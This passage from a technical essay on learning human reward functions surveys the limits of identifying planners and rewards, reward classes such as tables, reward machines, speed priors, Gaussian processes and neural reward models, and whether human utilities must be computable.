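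Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't work either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the imitation pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the reward function and planner to be equally complex excludes both pairs, but still allows one that acts like the indifferent pair in some states and like the imitation pair in the rest.

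### Assumptions about the planner

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude from this that people share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they didn't learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for the smallest set that a machine would need.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. They therefore make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares what a robot can learn about a person's rewards with and without this assumption. If the robot knows only that her average loss compared with the best policy approaches zero as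 she learns, it can generally learn only her preferred action in each state. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the robot can estimate her rewards, with a bound on the error that depends on how often she visits each state. But according to the paper, Boltzmann rationality would require her to have perfect estimates of her actions' values, which people with limited abilities don't have.

Systematic mistakes also mislead a robot that expects random ones. Suppose the robot assumes that the person with the button picks the wrong action 10% of the time. Each time she fails to press on log 1, the odds of B fall by a factor of nine relative to a module that is like B but heavily penalizes two presses in a row. After ten such failures, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 3.5 billion, and the robot wrongly concludes that she prefers not to press twice in a row.

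Economists who study dynamic discrete choice face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that economists and machine learning researchers solve it with different assumptions because they have different goals. With two states and two actions, there are four unknown rewards, but a policy provides only two free numbers, one probability for each state. Two further restrictions, one per state, make up the difference. In some cases, economists can assume the reward and infer a person's beliefs instead, for example when a player serving in a game gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

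One could also learn the planner from people whose rewards are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Mindermann and Armstrong's result and proposes this approach. In the button example, an experimenter could pay the person for an even number of presses, then for multiples of three, and see that she avoids pressing twice in a row in both cases. The robot could then discount the quirk when she pursues her own goals, provided she plans for them the same way she plans for paid tasks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports significant practical difficulties in an earlier experiment that learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps.

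Another prior favours planners that would do well with many goals. It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn if we drew reward functions from a simplicity prior, and gives more weight to planners with higher scores. On the logs 0; 1; 1, 0; and 1, 1, using modules A, B and C with their original probabilities, the intended planner scores 0.54, the indifferent one 0.35, the negated one 0.05 and the contrary one 0. This is the order we want, but the imitation pair's planner, which always maximizes, scores 0.99. The prior therefore gives perverse planners less weight, but it also favours the explanation that she never makes a mistake.

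### Agents and devices

The imitation pair calls someone rational for doing whatever she does, and in that sense a falling stone is rational too. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, address this by comparing two kinds of explanation. A device maps inputs to outputs directly, while an agent chooses actions that promote a goal. If $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that a mixture of agents and a mixture of devices give to the observed behaviour, and both kinds are equally likely at first, then

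$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

One experiment tested whether an object moving through a grid with four coloured balloons was better explained as an agent or as a device. Each agent had the goal of reaching one balloon and took the best action except for a fixed proportion of random errors. Devices reacted only to their last move and the cell in front of them. When the object ran in circles, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 900 to one. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. An object that headed for one balloon and then turned to another counted as an agent only when the model allowed agents to change their goals.

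These results depend on a list of four goals and a fixed type of planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the list with a universal prior over reward functions, but they acknowledge a difficulty with universal priors over devices. One device is an interpreter that can run any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description. Penalizing slow devices weakens this effect but may make everything look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's reward function.

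*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers another measure, but someone still has to supply either a known utility function or a class of candidates.

We could also require a reward function to be much shorter than the behaviour it explains. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, although its goal of winning at Go is simple. The imitation reward fails this test because it contains the whole policy. But program length alone isn't a suitable measure, since a short program could find the best policy from the rules of Go by an enormous search. The test must therefore also count the computing time needed to play well.

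Even a good measure of this kind may not identify what a person wants. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes treating something as an agent to predict it from treating it as an agent to satisfy its preferences. The five pairs in the button example predict the person's behaviour equally well, but would lead a robot to serve the person in very different ways.

### Rewards that no percept reveals

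The robot could know a person's reward function and still be unable to tell whether it is earning any reward. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates to a malaria charity. Alice does not perceive her reward because she may never see the result, but somebody could check whether the donation saved a life. Kosoy shows that learning can become impossible if no such check exists.

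Suppose a world has a good state worth 1 per step and a bad state worth 0, and the robot receives the same percept in both. Under one hypothesis, pressing a button leads to the good state and not pressing it leads to the bad one. Under the other, the reverse is true. The percepts never provide evidence about which hypothesis is true. If both are equally likely, every policy earns 0.5 per step on average, while a robot that knew the truth would earn 1.

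One could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, which the robot can calculate. This doesn't change any policy's expected utility, but it hides the loss. In the example, the new reward is always 0.5, so the robot appears to be doing as well as possible.

Kosoy's remedy is to define states by their observable consequences. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future percepts for every way the agent could act. If two states in a model give the same probabilities, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. In the example, the good and bad states become one, so no reward function can assign one a higher reward than the other.

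She also requires the reward function to be continuous and affine, which means that a mixture of states gets the weighted average of their rewards. Suppose only the next step matters, and the robot either hears a click or doesn't. An instrumental state is then a point in a square whose axes are the probability of a click after a press and the probability of a click after no press. The centre is an equal mixture of "always a click" and "never a click", and also of "a click only after a press" and "a click only after no press". These two mixtures are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. This rules out a reward function that gives 1 if the press makes no difference to the click and 0 if it does, because the mixtures would then have rewards of 1 and 0. No experiment could measure that reward either, since the robot can't both press and not press at the same step.

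Kosoy proves that these reward functions are exactly the ones that an experiment can estimate. Each has a procedure that ends with probability 1 and produces a bounded score whose average is the reward of the state in which it began. The experiment may be destructive. In one of her examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and the machinery ruins them if the shutter is opened to look at them.

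If both the procedure and its scoring rule are computable, a single program can describe them, and its length can determine the reward function's prior weight. Kosoy suggests using such a prior to extend a reward function from one world model to others, but leaves this for future work. Her definition also excludes some goals that seem reasonable. If an agent gets the same percept forever after it dies, all later states are one instrumental state with one reward. A bodyguard robot that dies to save someone then can't prefer the outcome in which that person survives to the one in which they don't.

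Experiments can measure a reward without showing that anyone wants it. Limiting the pool to computable functions doesn't help the robot identify which one the person wants, because if her policy is computable, so are all five pairs in the button example. The planner that ignores its reward function is then computable too, and every computable reward function fits her behaviour when paired with it. The robot still needs labels or assumptions about her planner to tell B from −B. Computability also doesn't prevent the robot from changing her behaviour to suit itself, which is a separate problem.

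## Smaller classes and continuous families of reward functions

A robot can only use hypotheses that it can evaluate, whether it learns from labels or behaviour. No machine can evaluate all computable reward functions, so practical learners use other classes. Some of these classes contain only computable functions, while in others almost none of the functions are computable.

A fourth module for the button example, M, gives a reward of 1 if the log contains more presses than steps without a press, and 0 otherwise. Its program is short, but it has to keep a count that can grow without limit. Module A depends only on the latest entry, while B and C depend on whether the number of presses is a multiple of two or three.

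### Lists, tables and weighted sums

The simplest class is a finite list, such as A, B and C. The designer can give the modules any positive weights, and a program can update them exactly. A few well-chosen labels are enough to search even a long list. But the list of A, B and C leaves out M, so no evidence can make the robot consider it.

A table has one adjustable number for each state of the environment. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a prior on such tables and updated it on an expert's actions, assuming the expert is Boltzmann-rational. To show why the robot needs a distribution over tables, they describe a world of four states in which the expert keeps returning to state 1. From there, the same action leads at random to state 1, 2 or 3. A high reward in any of these three states would explain the behaviour.

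They suggest different priors for different problems. A uniform prior between fixed limits suits a designer who knows nothing about the rewards. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on 0 is better. For tasks with a few goal states, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at the lowest and highest rewards, although their formula is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as common as low ones. For adventure games they use an Ising prior, a formula from physics that can make neighbouring states likely to have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked doesn't affect the reward once the agent has the treasure.

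Ramachandran and Amir also prove that a robot that will receive no more evidence should follow the best policy for the average reward function. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in the table, so its average value over all tables equals its value under the average table. Dewey's value learner averages its candidates in the same way, but it also takes future evidence into account.

The average has no simple formula, so their program estimates it by moving at random between tables, visiting probable ones more often. With $N$ states and a uniform prior, they prove that about $N^2$ moves are enough if the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. They argue that this condition hardly matters, because multiplying all rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the best policy. But if the rewards are tiny and the assumed rationality stays the same, the expert's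 choices are almost random under the model, so they provide little evidence about the rewards.

A table becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* therefore uses tables for small problems and weighted sums for large ones. A weighted sum has the form

$$r(h) = w_1 \varphi_1(h) + \dots + w_k \varphi_k(h),$$

where the designer chooses the features $\varphi_i$ and the robot learns the weights $w_i$. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of a task where it is hard to specify how to trade off different aims. The weights describe this trade-off, but the designer still has to know what the aims are. A common prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution.

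A table is the special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. If the state is the latest log entry, a table can express A but not B, C or M. The weighted sums include A, B and C if there is one feature for a press in the latest entry, one for an even number of presses and one for a number of presses that is a multiple of three.

Features can contain the necessary information and still not be enough for a weighted sum to represent the reward function. Suppose the features are the latest entry $x$ and the one before it, $y$, where 1 is a press, and the human wants the two entries to differ. The weighted sum has to be 0 when both entries are 0 and 1 when exactly one is a press. Any constant term must then be 0 and both weights must be 1, which gives two presses in a row a reward of 2 instead of 0. Adding the product $xy$ as a third feature, with a weight of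 −2, solves the problem.

### What Markov rewards cannot express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) ask which tasks such rewards can express in a finite environment. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each of these three definitions, they prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

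The reason is easiest to see in a version of another of their examples. A robot moves back and forth between two rooms with a button in each. It should press the button in exactly one room, and either room will do. Let $x$ be the total discounted reward that the robot gains by always pressing in room 1 instead of never pressing there, and let $y$ be the same for room 2. Pressing doesn't affect the robot's movements, so the four policies are worth the following amounts more than never pressing:

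| Policy | Extra value |
|---|---|
| Never press | 0 |
| Press only in room 1 | $x$ |
| Press only in room 2 | $y$ |
| Press in both rooms | $x + y$ |

Both acceptable policies must be better than never pressing, so $x$ and $y$ must be positive. But then pressing in both rooms is the best policy, although it is unacceptable.

Some tasks are possible only if the acceptable policies can differ in value. Suppose that pressing in both rooms is the only unacceptable policy. If the other three must be equally good, $x$ and $y$ must both be 0, so pressing in both rooms is just as good. If they can differ, a penalty of 1 for each press makes pressing in both rooms worse than the other three.

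Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a given task and environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

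These results depend on what the state contains. If the state also records whether the robot pressed in the previous room, a Markov reward can be 1 whenever the robot does the opposite in the current room. If the state contains the whole history, every reward function is Markov, but a table would need a separate entry for every history.

### Reward machines

A reward machine adds a limited memory to a Markov reward. As defined in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), it has finitely many internal states. At each step, it receives a list of the events that just occurred, moves to a new internal state and outputs a reward function for that step. A simple reward machine outputs a number instead.

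In their main example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations. The machine stays in one state until the agent has the coffee, then moves to another, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the task in either state. A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, rewards can depend on the history, as long as finitely many regular expressions (patterns of the kind used in text searches) can distinguish the relevant histories.

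Simple reward machines for A, B and C need one, two and three states. No reward machine can implement M if it sees only presses and non-presses:

1. Suppose a machine with $k$ states implements M. Consider the logs that consist of $1, 2, \dots, k+1$ presses.
2. There are more logs than states, so two of them, with $i$ and $j$ presses and $i < j$, leave the machine in the same state.
3. Add $i$ steps without a press to both logs. The machine receives the same inputs from the same state, so it gives both the same final reward.
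4. The first log now has equal numbers of presses and non-presses, so M pays 0. The second has more presses, so M pays 1.

A machine with a thousand states can still agree with M until the difference between the two counts grows too large. The designer must also choose which events the machine receives. If the coffee machine doesn't receive an event for broken decorations, extra states won't let it detect them.

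The class of machines is finite if the number of states, the set of inputs and the finite set of rewards are fixed. For $n$ states, $m$ inputs and $G$ rewards, there are $(nG)^{nm}$ ways to fill in the machine's table. With two inputs and two rewards, that is 46,656 for three states and about 17 million for four.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a machine from an expert's behaviour, without labels. Their prior gives each table entry a 3/4 chance of giving reward 0 and a 3/5 chance of leaving the machine in its current state. They give the learner the number of states and the possible rewards.

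They tested it on three grid tasks. In the first, a robot had to recharge while avoiding lava and dry off after any contact with water. The second was the coffee task, and the third was a version of it with weak coffee worth 1 and strong coffee worth 2. For each task, they ran the search three times and kept the machine with the highest score. An agent then spent 100 episodes following the best policy for that machine.

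| Task | Machine states | Demonstration | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak or strong coffee | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent did better than the expert in the coffee tasks because the expert made random errors. This is a good result, but the worlds were tiny and the expert's errors followed the model that the learner assumed.

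The learner also isn't fully Bayesian. It assumes that the demonstrator is about 150 times as likely to choose one action over another if the first is worth 0.1 more, so the evidence overwhelms the prior and the search gets stuck. Topper and colleagues therefore raise the probability of the evidence to the power $1/T$ but leave the prior unchanged. In the coffee task, the final $T$ is 300, so 10,000 demonstrated steps count as much as 33 normally would.

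They also look for the single best machine, because they consider it unclear what an average of several machines would mean. Running the machines side by side and averaging their rewards for each log would give another reward machine, but combining ten machines with four states each may take $4^{10}$ states, about a million.

Choosing only the best machine also removes most of the prior's preference for the simpler module, A. If all machines must have two states and be able to reach both, twelve of them implement A and one implements B. Under Topper and colleagues' prior, the twelve together have about 11 times the weight of B's machine, but the most probable of the twelve has only 1.5 times that weight.

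### Programs with a time limit

A program that can use more memory as the log grows can easily compute M. A limit of $1000t^2$ instructions at step $t$ leaves ample time for all four modules, and a designer can weight the programs by $2^{-\text{length}}$ as usual.

| Class | A | B | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One number for each possible latest entry | Yes | No | No | No |
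| Weighted sums of the three features above | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward machines with up to three states | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Programs limited to $1000t^2$ instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some natural goals take too long to evaluate within any limit of this kind. One example is a module that outputs 1 when the log describes a winning position in chess, where the board can be any size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play chess perfectly on such boards grows exponentially with the size of the board.

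The speed prior has no such limit. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version that gives a sequence $x$ the weight

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum includes every program $p$ that prints $x$, $|p|$ is its length in bits and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit of code. Schmidhuber's original speed prior is similar but, up to a constant factor, counts each bit of code twice. Under $S_{Kt}$, the sequences that no program can print within $t$ steps have a combined weight of at most $1/t$.

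The limit on mistakes is weaker than under the universal prior. Suppose a 40-bit program prints the first $n$ rewards in $n^2$ steps, and the learner always predicts the more probable next reward. The right sequence has a weight of at least $2^{-40}/n^2$, and each mistake at least halves the remaining weight, so the learner makes at most $40 + 2\log_2 n$ mistakes. This limit is about 60 for the first thousand rewards and 80 for the first million. Under the universal prior, it stays at 40.

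Filan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, the number of errors grows at most in proportion to $\log n$. For random sequences whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the expected loss is at most on the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ more than that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities. They prove the first result for Schmidhuber's version too, but suspect that the second doesn't hold for it.

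Both priors are computable, but no program can approximate either to a fixed percentage in polynomial time. If a program could, a polynomial-time version of Putnam's diagonal argument would give a sequence that the program always predicts wrongly, although it should make few errors on that sequence. The known methods need exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for $S_{Kt}$. If a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time and computing $S_{Kt}$ takes exponential time. A fixed time limit is less general but bounds the time needed to evaluate each program.

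### Gaussian processes

A designer can also put a prior directly on functions, without using programs. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values on any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The designer chooses an average value for each input and a kernel $k(h, h')$, which gives the covariance between the values at $h$ and $h'$. A large covariance means the two values probably lie on the same side of their averages.

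For example, suppose that the reward depends only on the number of presses, with an average of 0.5 and the kernel

$$k(i,j) = 0.25 \times 0.8^{|i-j|}$$

for logs with $i$ and $j$ presses. Before any labels, every reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. The human now gives a log with two presses a reward of 1, and her labels have random errors with a variance of 0.0625. The expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.90 for two presses, 0.82 for three and 0.57 for ten. The standard deviations fall to 0.22, 0.35 and 0.49, so the robot remains almost as uncertain about ten presses as it was before.

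For any number of labels, the expected reward of a log $h$ is

$$m(h) = \mu + \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the prior average, $\mathbf{y}$ lists the labels, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their errors, $K$ contains the covariances between the labelled logs, and $\mathbf{k}$ contains their covariances with $h$. A program can calculate this if it can compute the kernel. The standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of labels, or on the order of $10^{12}$ operations for 10,000 labels. The prior allows arbitrarily large rewards, but the averages are finite because large values are so improbable under a Gaussian distribution.

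Yet this prior gives probability 0 to the set of all computable functions:

1. Take any log $h$ whose reward is uncertain. Its distribution is a bell curve, so the probability that the reward exactly equals any particular number is 0.
2. The random function can be identical to a given computable function $g$ only if its reward for $h$ is exactly $g(h)$. This has probability 0.
3. There are countably many computable functions, and countably many zeros add up to 0.

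The only exception is the degenerate case where no reward is uncertain, so the prior puts all its probability on the average function.

The same proof applies to a weighted sum with Gaussian weights, but there the difference hardly matters, because we can round the weights to fractions and get a computable function with almost the same rewards, at least if the features are bounded. This doesn't work for the Gaussian process above. Given any rewards for smaller numbers of presses, the reward for the next number has a standard deviation of at least 0.3, so any program's output has at most a 27% chance of being within 0.1 of it. The chance that a program's first ten outputs are all this close is below two in a million, and the chance that all its outputs are this close is 0.

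Inference can therefore be computable even when the hypotheses aren't. The robot calculates only averages over the random functions, and these averages depend on finitely many labels and covariances. It never has to evaluate an individual function. By contrast, each total program in the universal prior can be run on any input, but no program can compute the average over all of them.

However, a Gaussian process gives no hypothesis the positive weight that would guarantee a limit on mistakes. Suppose the right module is B and the human gives exact labels for zero presses, one press, two presses and so on. With the kernel above, the robot predicts a reward of 0.9 for the next number of presses if the last reward was 1, and 0.1 if it was 0. B's rewards alternate, so the robot is wrong every time, however many labels it has seen. A learner with the universal prior would make at most one mistake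 for each bit of B's program.

Replacing 0.8 with −0.8 in the kernel fixes this, because neighbouring numbers of presses then tend to have opposite rewards. But neither kernel can express A, since both give the same reward to all logs with the same number of presses. Kernels that treat every log as partly independent of the others give positive probability to functions as close as we like to A, B, C or M on any finite set of logs, but the kernel still determines what rewards the robot expects for the other logs.

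### When a computable prior has an uncomputable posterior

*On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) shows that no program can update some computable priors on computable evidence, but Gaussian processes are a favourable case.

Their simplest example, restated in terms of rewards, has a robot observe a number with infinitely many digits. Two modules are equally likely. If the first is right, the number is a random fraction between 0 and 1. If the second is right, it is drawn uniformly from that interval, so it is irrational with probability 1. The exact number determines which module is right, but no finite string of its digits is enough. The posterior is therefore discontinuous everywhere, and no program can compute it.

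Their main theorem shows that discontinuity isn't the only obstacle. Adapted to rewards, it works as follows:

1. Let modules $0, 1, 2, \dots$ have prior probabilities of 4/5, 4/25, 4/125 and so on. If module $n$ is right, the robot observes a number $x$ whose binary digits appear one at a time while program $n$ runs.
2. The digits are fair coin tosses, with one exception. At the step where program $n$ halts, the digit is 0 with a probability of 2/3. If the program never halts, all the digits are fair. A program can generate as many digits as required, so the joint distribution is computable.
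3. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of module $n$ by 1 if program $n$ never halts. If it does halt, the factor is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on whether the special digit is 0 or 1.
4. The sum of these new weights, multiplied by 15/4, is a number whose base-5 digits show which programs halt. Digit $n$ is 3 if program $n$ runs forever, and 2 or 4 if it halts.
5. To compute the posterior of even one module, the robot has to divide by this sum. A program that could do this would therefore solve the halting problem.

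Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program can compute this posterior on any set of observations with a total probability above 5/6. In a smoother version of the example, the posterior is continuous everywhere but still uncomputable.

Most practical learners avoid the problem. A program can compute the posterior if the evidence consists of discrete values with positive probability, such as labels of 0 and 1. It can also do so if each hypothesis gives the observation a bounded, computable probability density, or if the observation contains independent noise with such a density, like Gaussian errors in the labels. But a designer can't always approximate the posterior for an exact measurement by adding artificial noise, because no general program can calculate how small the noise must be to reach a given accuracy.

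A computable posterior can also take too long to compute. Cryptographers use functions that are believed to be easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. If the robot observes the output of such a function, its posterior over the inputs is computable, but finding a probable input is as hard as reversing the function.

### Neural reward models

Developers of language models often train a neural network to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The usual model gives each answer a reward and sets the probability that she prefers the first to

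$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so comparisons of answers to the same question can't determine a constant added to all of them.

Networks of a fixed size with finite-precision weights form a finite class. For example, a network with a million 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings. Each setting defines a program that returns a reward after a fixed amount of arithmetic, so every program in the class halts and every reward function is computable.

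This size is a poor guide to how many labels the network needs. If all settings were equally likely and each gave a different function, the bound for random samples would require over 200 million exact labels for an error of 5%. But many settings produce the same function, and random weights produce simple functions much more often than complex ones, so the prior over functions is far from uniform.

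A network that reads the log one entry at a time and stores its memory in a fixed number of bits is also a reward machine. With 1,000 memory values of 16 bits each, it has up to $2^{16{,}000}$ states, far more than any robot could use, but it still can't implement M on logs of every length. It may also fail on much shorter logs if training doesn't find weights that count correctly.

The exact posterior over so many settings is impractical to compute. One approximation keeps most of the network fixed, uses the outputs of its last hidden layer as features and puts a Gaussian prior on the final weights. The robot is then uncertain about how much each feature matters, but not about whether the network has learned the right features. Another approximation trains several networks from different random starting weights and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. However, networks trained on the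 same data may all make the same mistake and agree on the wrong reward.

In the 1990s, Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and suitable random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer gets wider. Every finite-precision network of this kind is computable, but a function drawn from a non-degenerate limiting process is uncomputable with probability 1.

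## Values that no program computes

A Gaussian process lets a robot learn about reward functions that no program computes, but a designer might doubt that anybody has values of this kind. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes a simple preference that no computable utility function expresses. In a comment below the post, he recalls a view that was once natural on the forum LessWrong, that uncomputable human utility functions make no sense "unless you think the brain is uncomputable". Spelled out, the argument is:

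1. A person's judgements about what is good come from her brain.
2. A computer with enough time and memory could do whatever her brain does.
3. Her values are what those judgements express.
4. A robot can serve only values that it can evaluate.

If a computable brain produces the judgements and those judgements express the values, the values seem to be computable too. Even if they weren't, a robot that can pursue only values it can evaluate could not act on them.

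### What a computable brain implies

The claim that brains are computable is the safest part of the argument. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild (2024) thinks that humans, other animals and possibly some algorithms are most likely computable agents, and considers this assumption permissive because it puts no limit on time or memory. But the claim covers only the function from what reaches a person's brain to what she says. If her brain amplifies random noise, a program may be able to calculate the probability of each verdict but not reproduce the verdicts themselves.

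In addition, a brain judges descriptions, such as "a press occurs at some time", and never a complete infinite history. A program that imitates the person could read this description and answer "good" within a second. But the description defines a utility for every infinite log, and no program can compute that utility. A computable brain can therefore express an uncomputable value, just as a mathematician can define the halting module without being able to calculate its rewards.

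The claim that her values are what her judgements express could also refer to either the verdict she would give now or the one she would settle on if she reflected forever. Suppose she wants to give the rewards of the halting module, and every day she runs the relevant program a little longer before she answers. A computer could predict her answer on any given day, but no program can compute all her final answers. If she can change her mind any finite number of times about each history, her final verdicts can form any limit-computable function.

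This only works if her memory is unlimited. A deterministic brain with $N$ bits of memory and no new input has at most $2^N$ states, so it must repeat one within $2^N$ steps and then cycle forever. A program can simulate the brain until a state repeats, then read off the final verdict or find that there isn't one. The verdict she would give after a thousand years is computable even if she has unlimited notebooks. Reflection therefore leads to uncomputable values only if the designer idealizes her as someone who lives forever and keeps adding to her notes.

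### What a robot has to evaluate

A robot that maximizes expected utility needs only estimates good enough to compare its actions, not the exact utility of any complete history. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of pressing the button at every step, and the utility is 1 if a press ever occurs. The robot can't compute this utility from the log. But the chance of no press in the first $t$ steps is $0.9^t$, which goes to 0, so the expected utility is 1.

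Conversely, a computable utility function may be useless to a robot because evaluating it can take too long. The robot needs to estimate expected utilities under its own beliefs in the time it has. Whether it can do so depends on both those beliefs and the utility function.

### Demski's button

In Demski's example, the utility is 10 if the agent ever presses a button and −10 otherwise. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, but waiting forever is the worst outcome. This is a version of the procrastination paradox. The utility function is discontinuous at the log with no presses, so it isn't computable. Demski adds that even if the description of the world includes the agent's own source code, the agent can't necessarily tell whether it will ever press.

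Requiring utilities to be computable excludes the paradox, and someone who believes in that requirement could welcome this. But it also excludes a preference that seems reasonable. A mathematician may want somebody to prove a conjecture eventually and not care when. Discounting later proofs would make her utility function computable but would misrepresent what she wants.

Demski argues more broadly against the assumption that utility is a function of complete physical worlds. If a world is a list of facts about particles, the utility function has to determine from those facts whether the world contains beauty or consciousness. He proposes instead to start from the things the agent can think about, so that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks.

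### Values for events

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a suitable theory in the 1960s. It assigns probabilities and values to events, which are anything the agent can have beliefs about, such as "a press occurs by step 10". Events can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The theory doesn't need complete histories, which would be events that leave nothing open. As Demski points out, its axioms even assume that one can always add more detail to an event.

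The values have to fit together. If events $A$ and $B$ exclude each other and at least one has a positive probability, then

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

In ordinary decision theory, this equation follows from a utility function on worlds. Jeffrey and Bolker impose it directly on the values of events.

For example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never press the button, and a chance of $2^{-(t+1)}$ that it will first press it at step $t$. After $n$ steps without a press, the probability of a later press is $1/(1+2^n)$. With Demski's utilities, the robot's situation is then worth

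$$V_n = \frac{20}{1+2^n} - 10,$$

which is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one step and −9.98 after ten. A program can calculate all these numbers. Pressing immediately is worth 10, so the robot does that, without ever having to evaluate an infinite log.

A utility function still exists in this example. If values are bounded and the policy is fixed, Joseph Doob's convergence theorem implies that the values of longer and longer initial parts of a log converge with probability 1. Here they converge to 10 or −10, which are Demski's utilities. The robot uses only the values of the initial parts, which are computable even though their limit isn't.

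The disadvantage for a value learner is that $V$ mixes what a person wants with what she believes. Suppose she is certain that the robot will eventually press the button. She then gives a value of 10 to every log that doesn't yet contain a press, however long it is, and her values satisfy the equation. A robot that copied her values and beliefs would assign no loss to waiting at any step, so it might never press the button.

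Demski describes a similar problem for the version of the theory he prefers, which uses logical induction. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. The agent has no utility function, only expectations that it may update in any way that isn't too easy to exploit. In the simple button example, any doubt about its future behaviour makes the agent press the button. But if waiting has some benefit, the agent may wait forever while always expecting to stop, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether it ever will. Demski counts this as a possible alignment problem and leaves open how feedback could prevent it.

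### A button controlled by a random program

A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that describing values in terms of particles is a problem, but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory was neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, since researchers don't yet understand agents with computable ones well. The reviewer's main technical objection was that computable beliefs don't always lead to computable expected utilities.

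The counterexample is a button controlled by a random program, each bit of which is chosen by a fair coin toss. If the program halts after exactly $n$ steps, the button is pressed at step $n$.

1. These beliefs about the log are computable. A program can read at most $n$ bits in $n$ steps, so a machine can find the probability of a press at step $n$ by checking finitely many cases.
2. The probability that a press ever occurs is the probability that a random program halts. This number is known as Chaitin's constant, $\Omega$.
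3. Suppose a machine could compute $\Omega$ to any precision. It could then run all programs side by side until the ones that had halted accounted for all but less than $2^{-n}$ of $\Omega$.
4. An $n$-bit program that was still running would add $2^{-n}$ to the total if it halted, which is too much. It therefore never halts, and the machine has solved the halting problem for programs of $n$ bits.

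Suppose the robot gains 1 if the button is ever pressed, but loses 0.3 if it presses the button itself. It should press the button if the chance that the button would otherwise be pressed is below 70%. The robot can raise its lower bound on that chance by running programs. If the bound passes 70%, the robot knows that it should not press the button. While the bound is lower, the robot can't tell whether it will eventually pass 70%.

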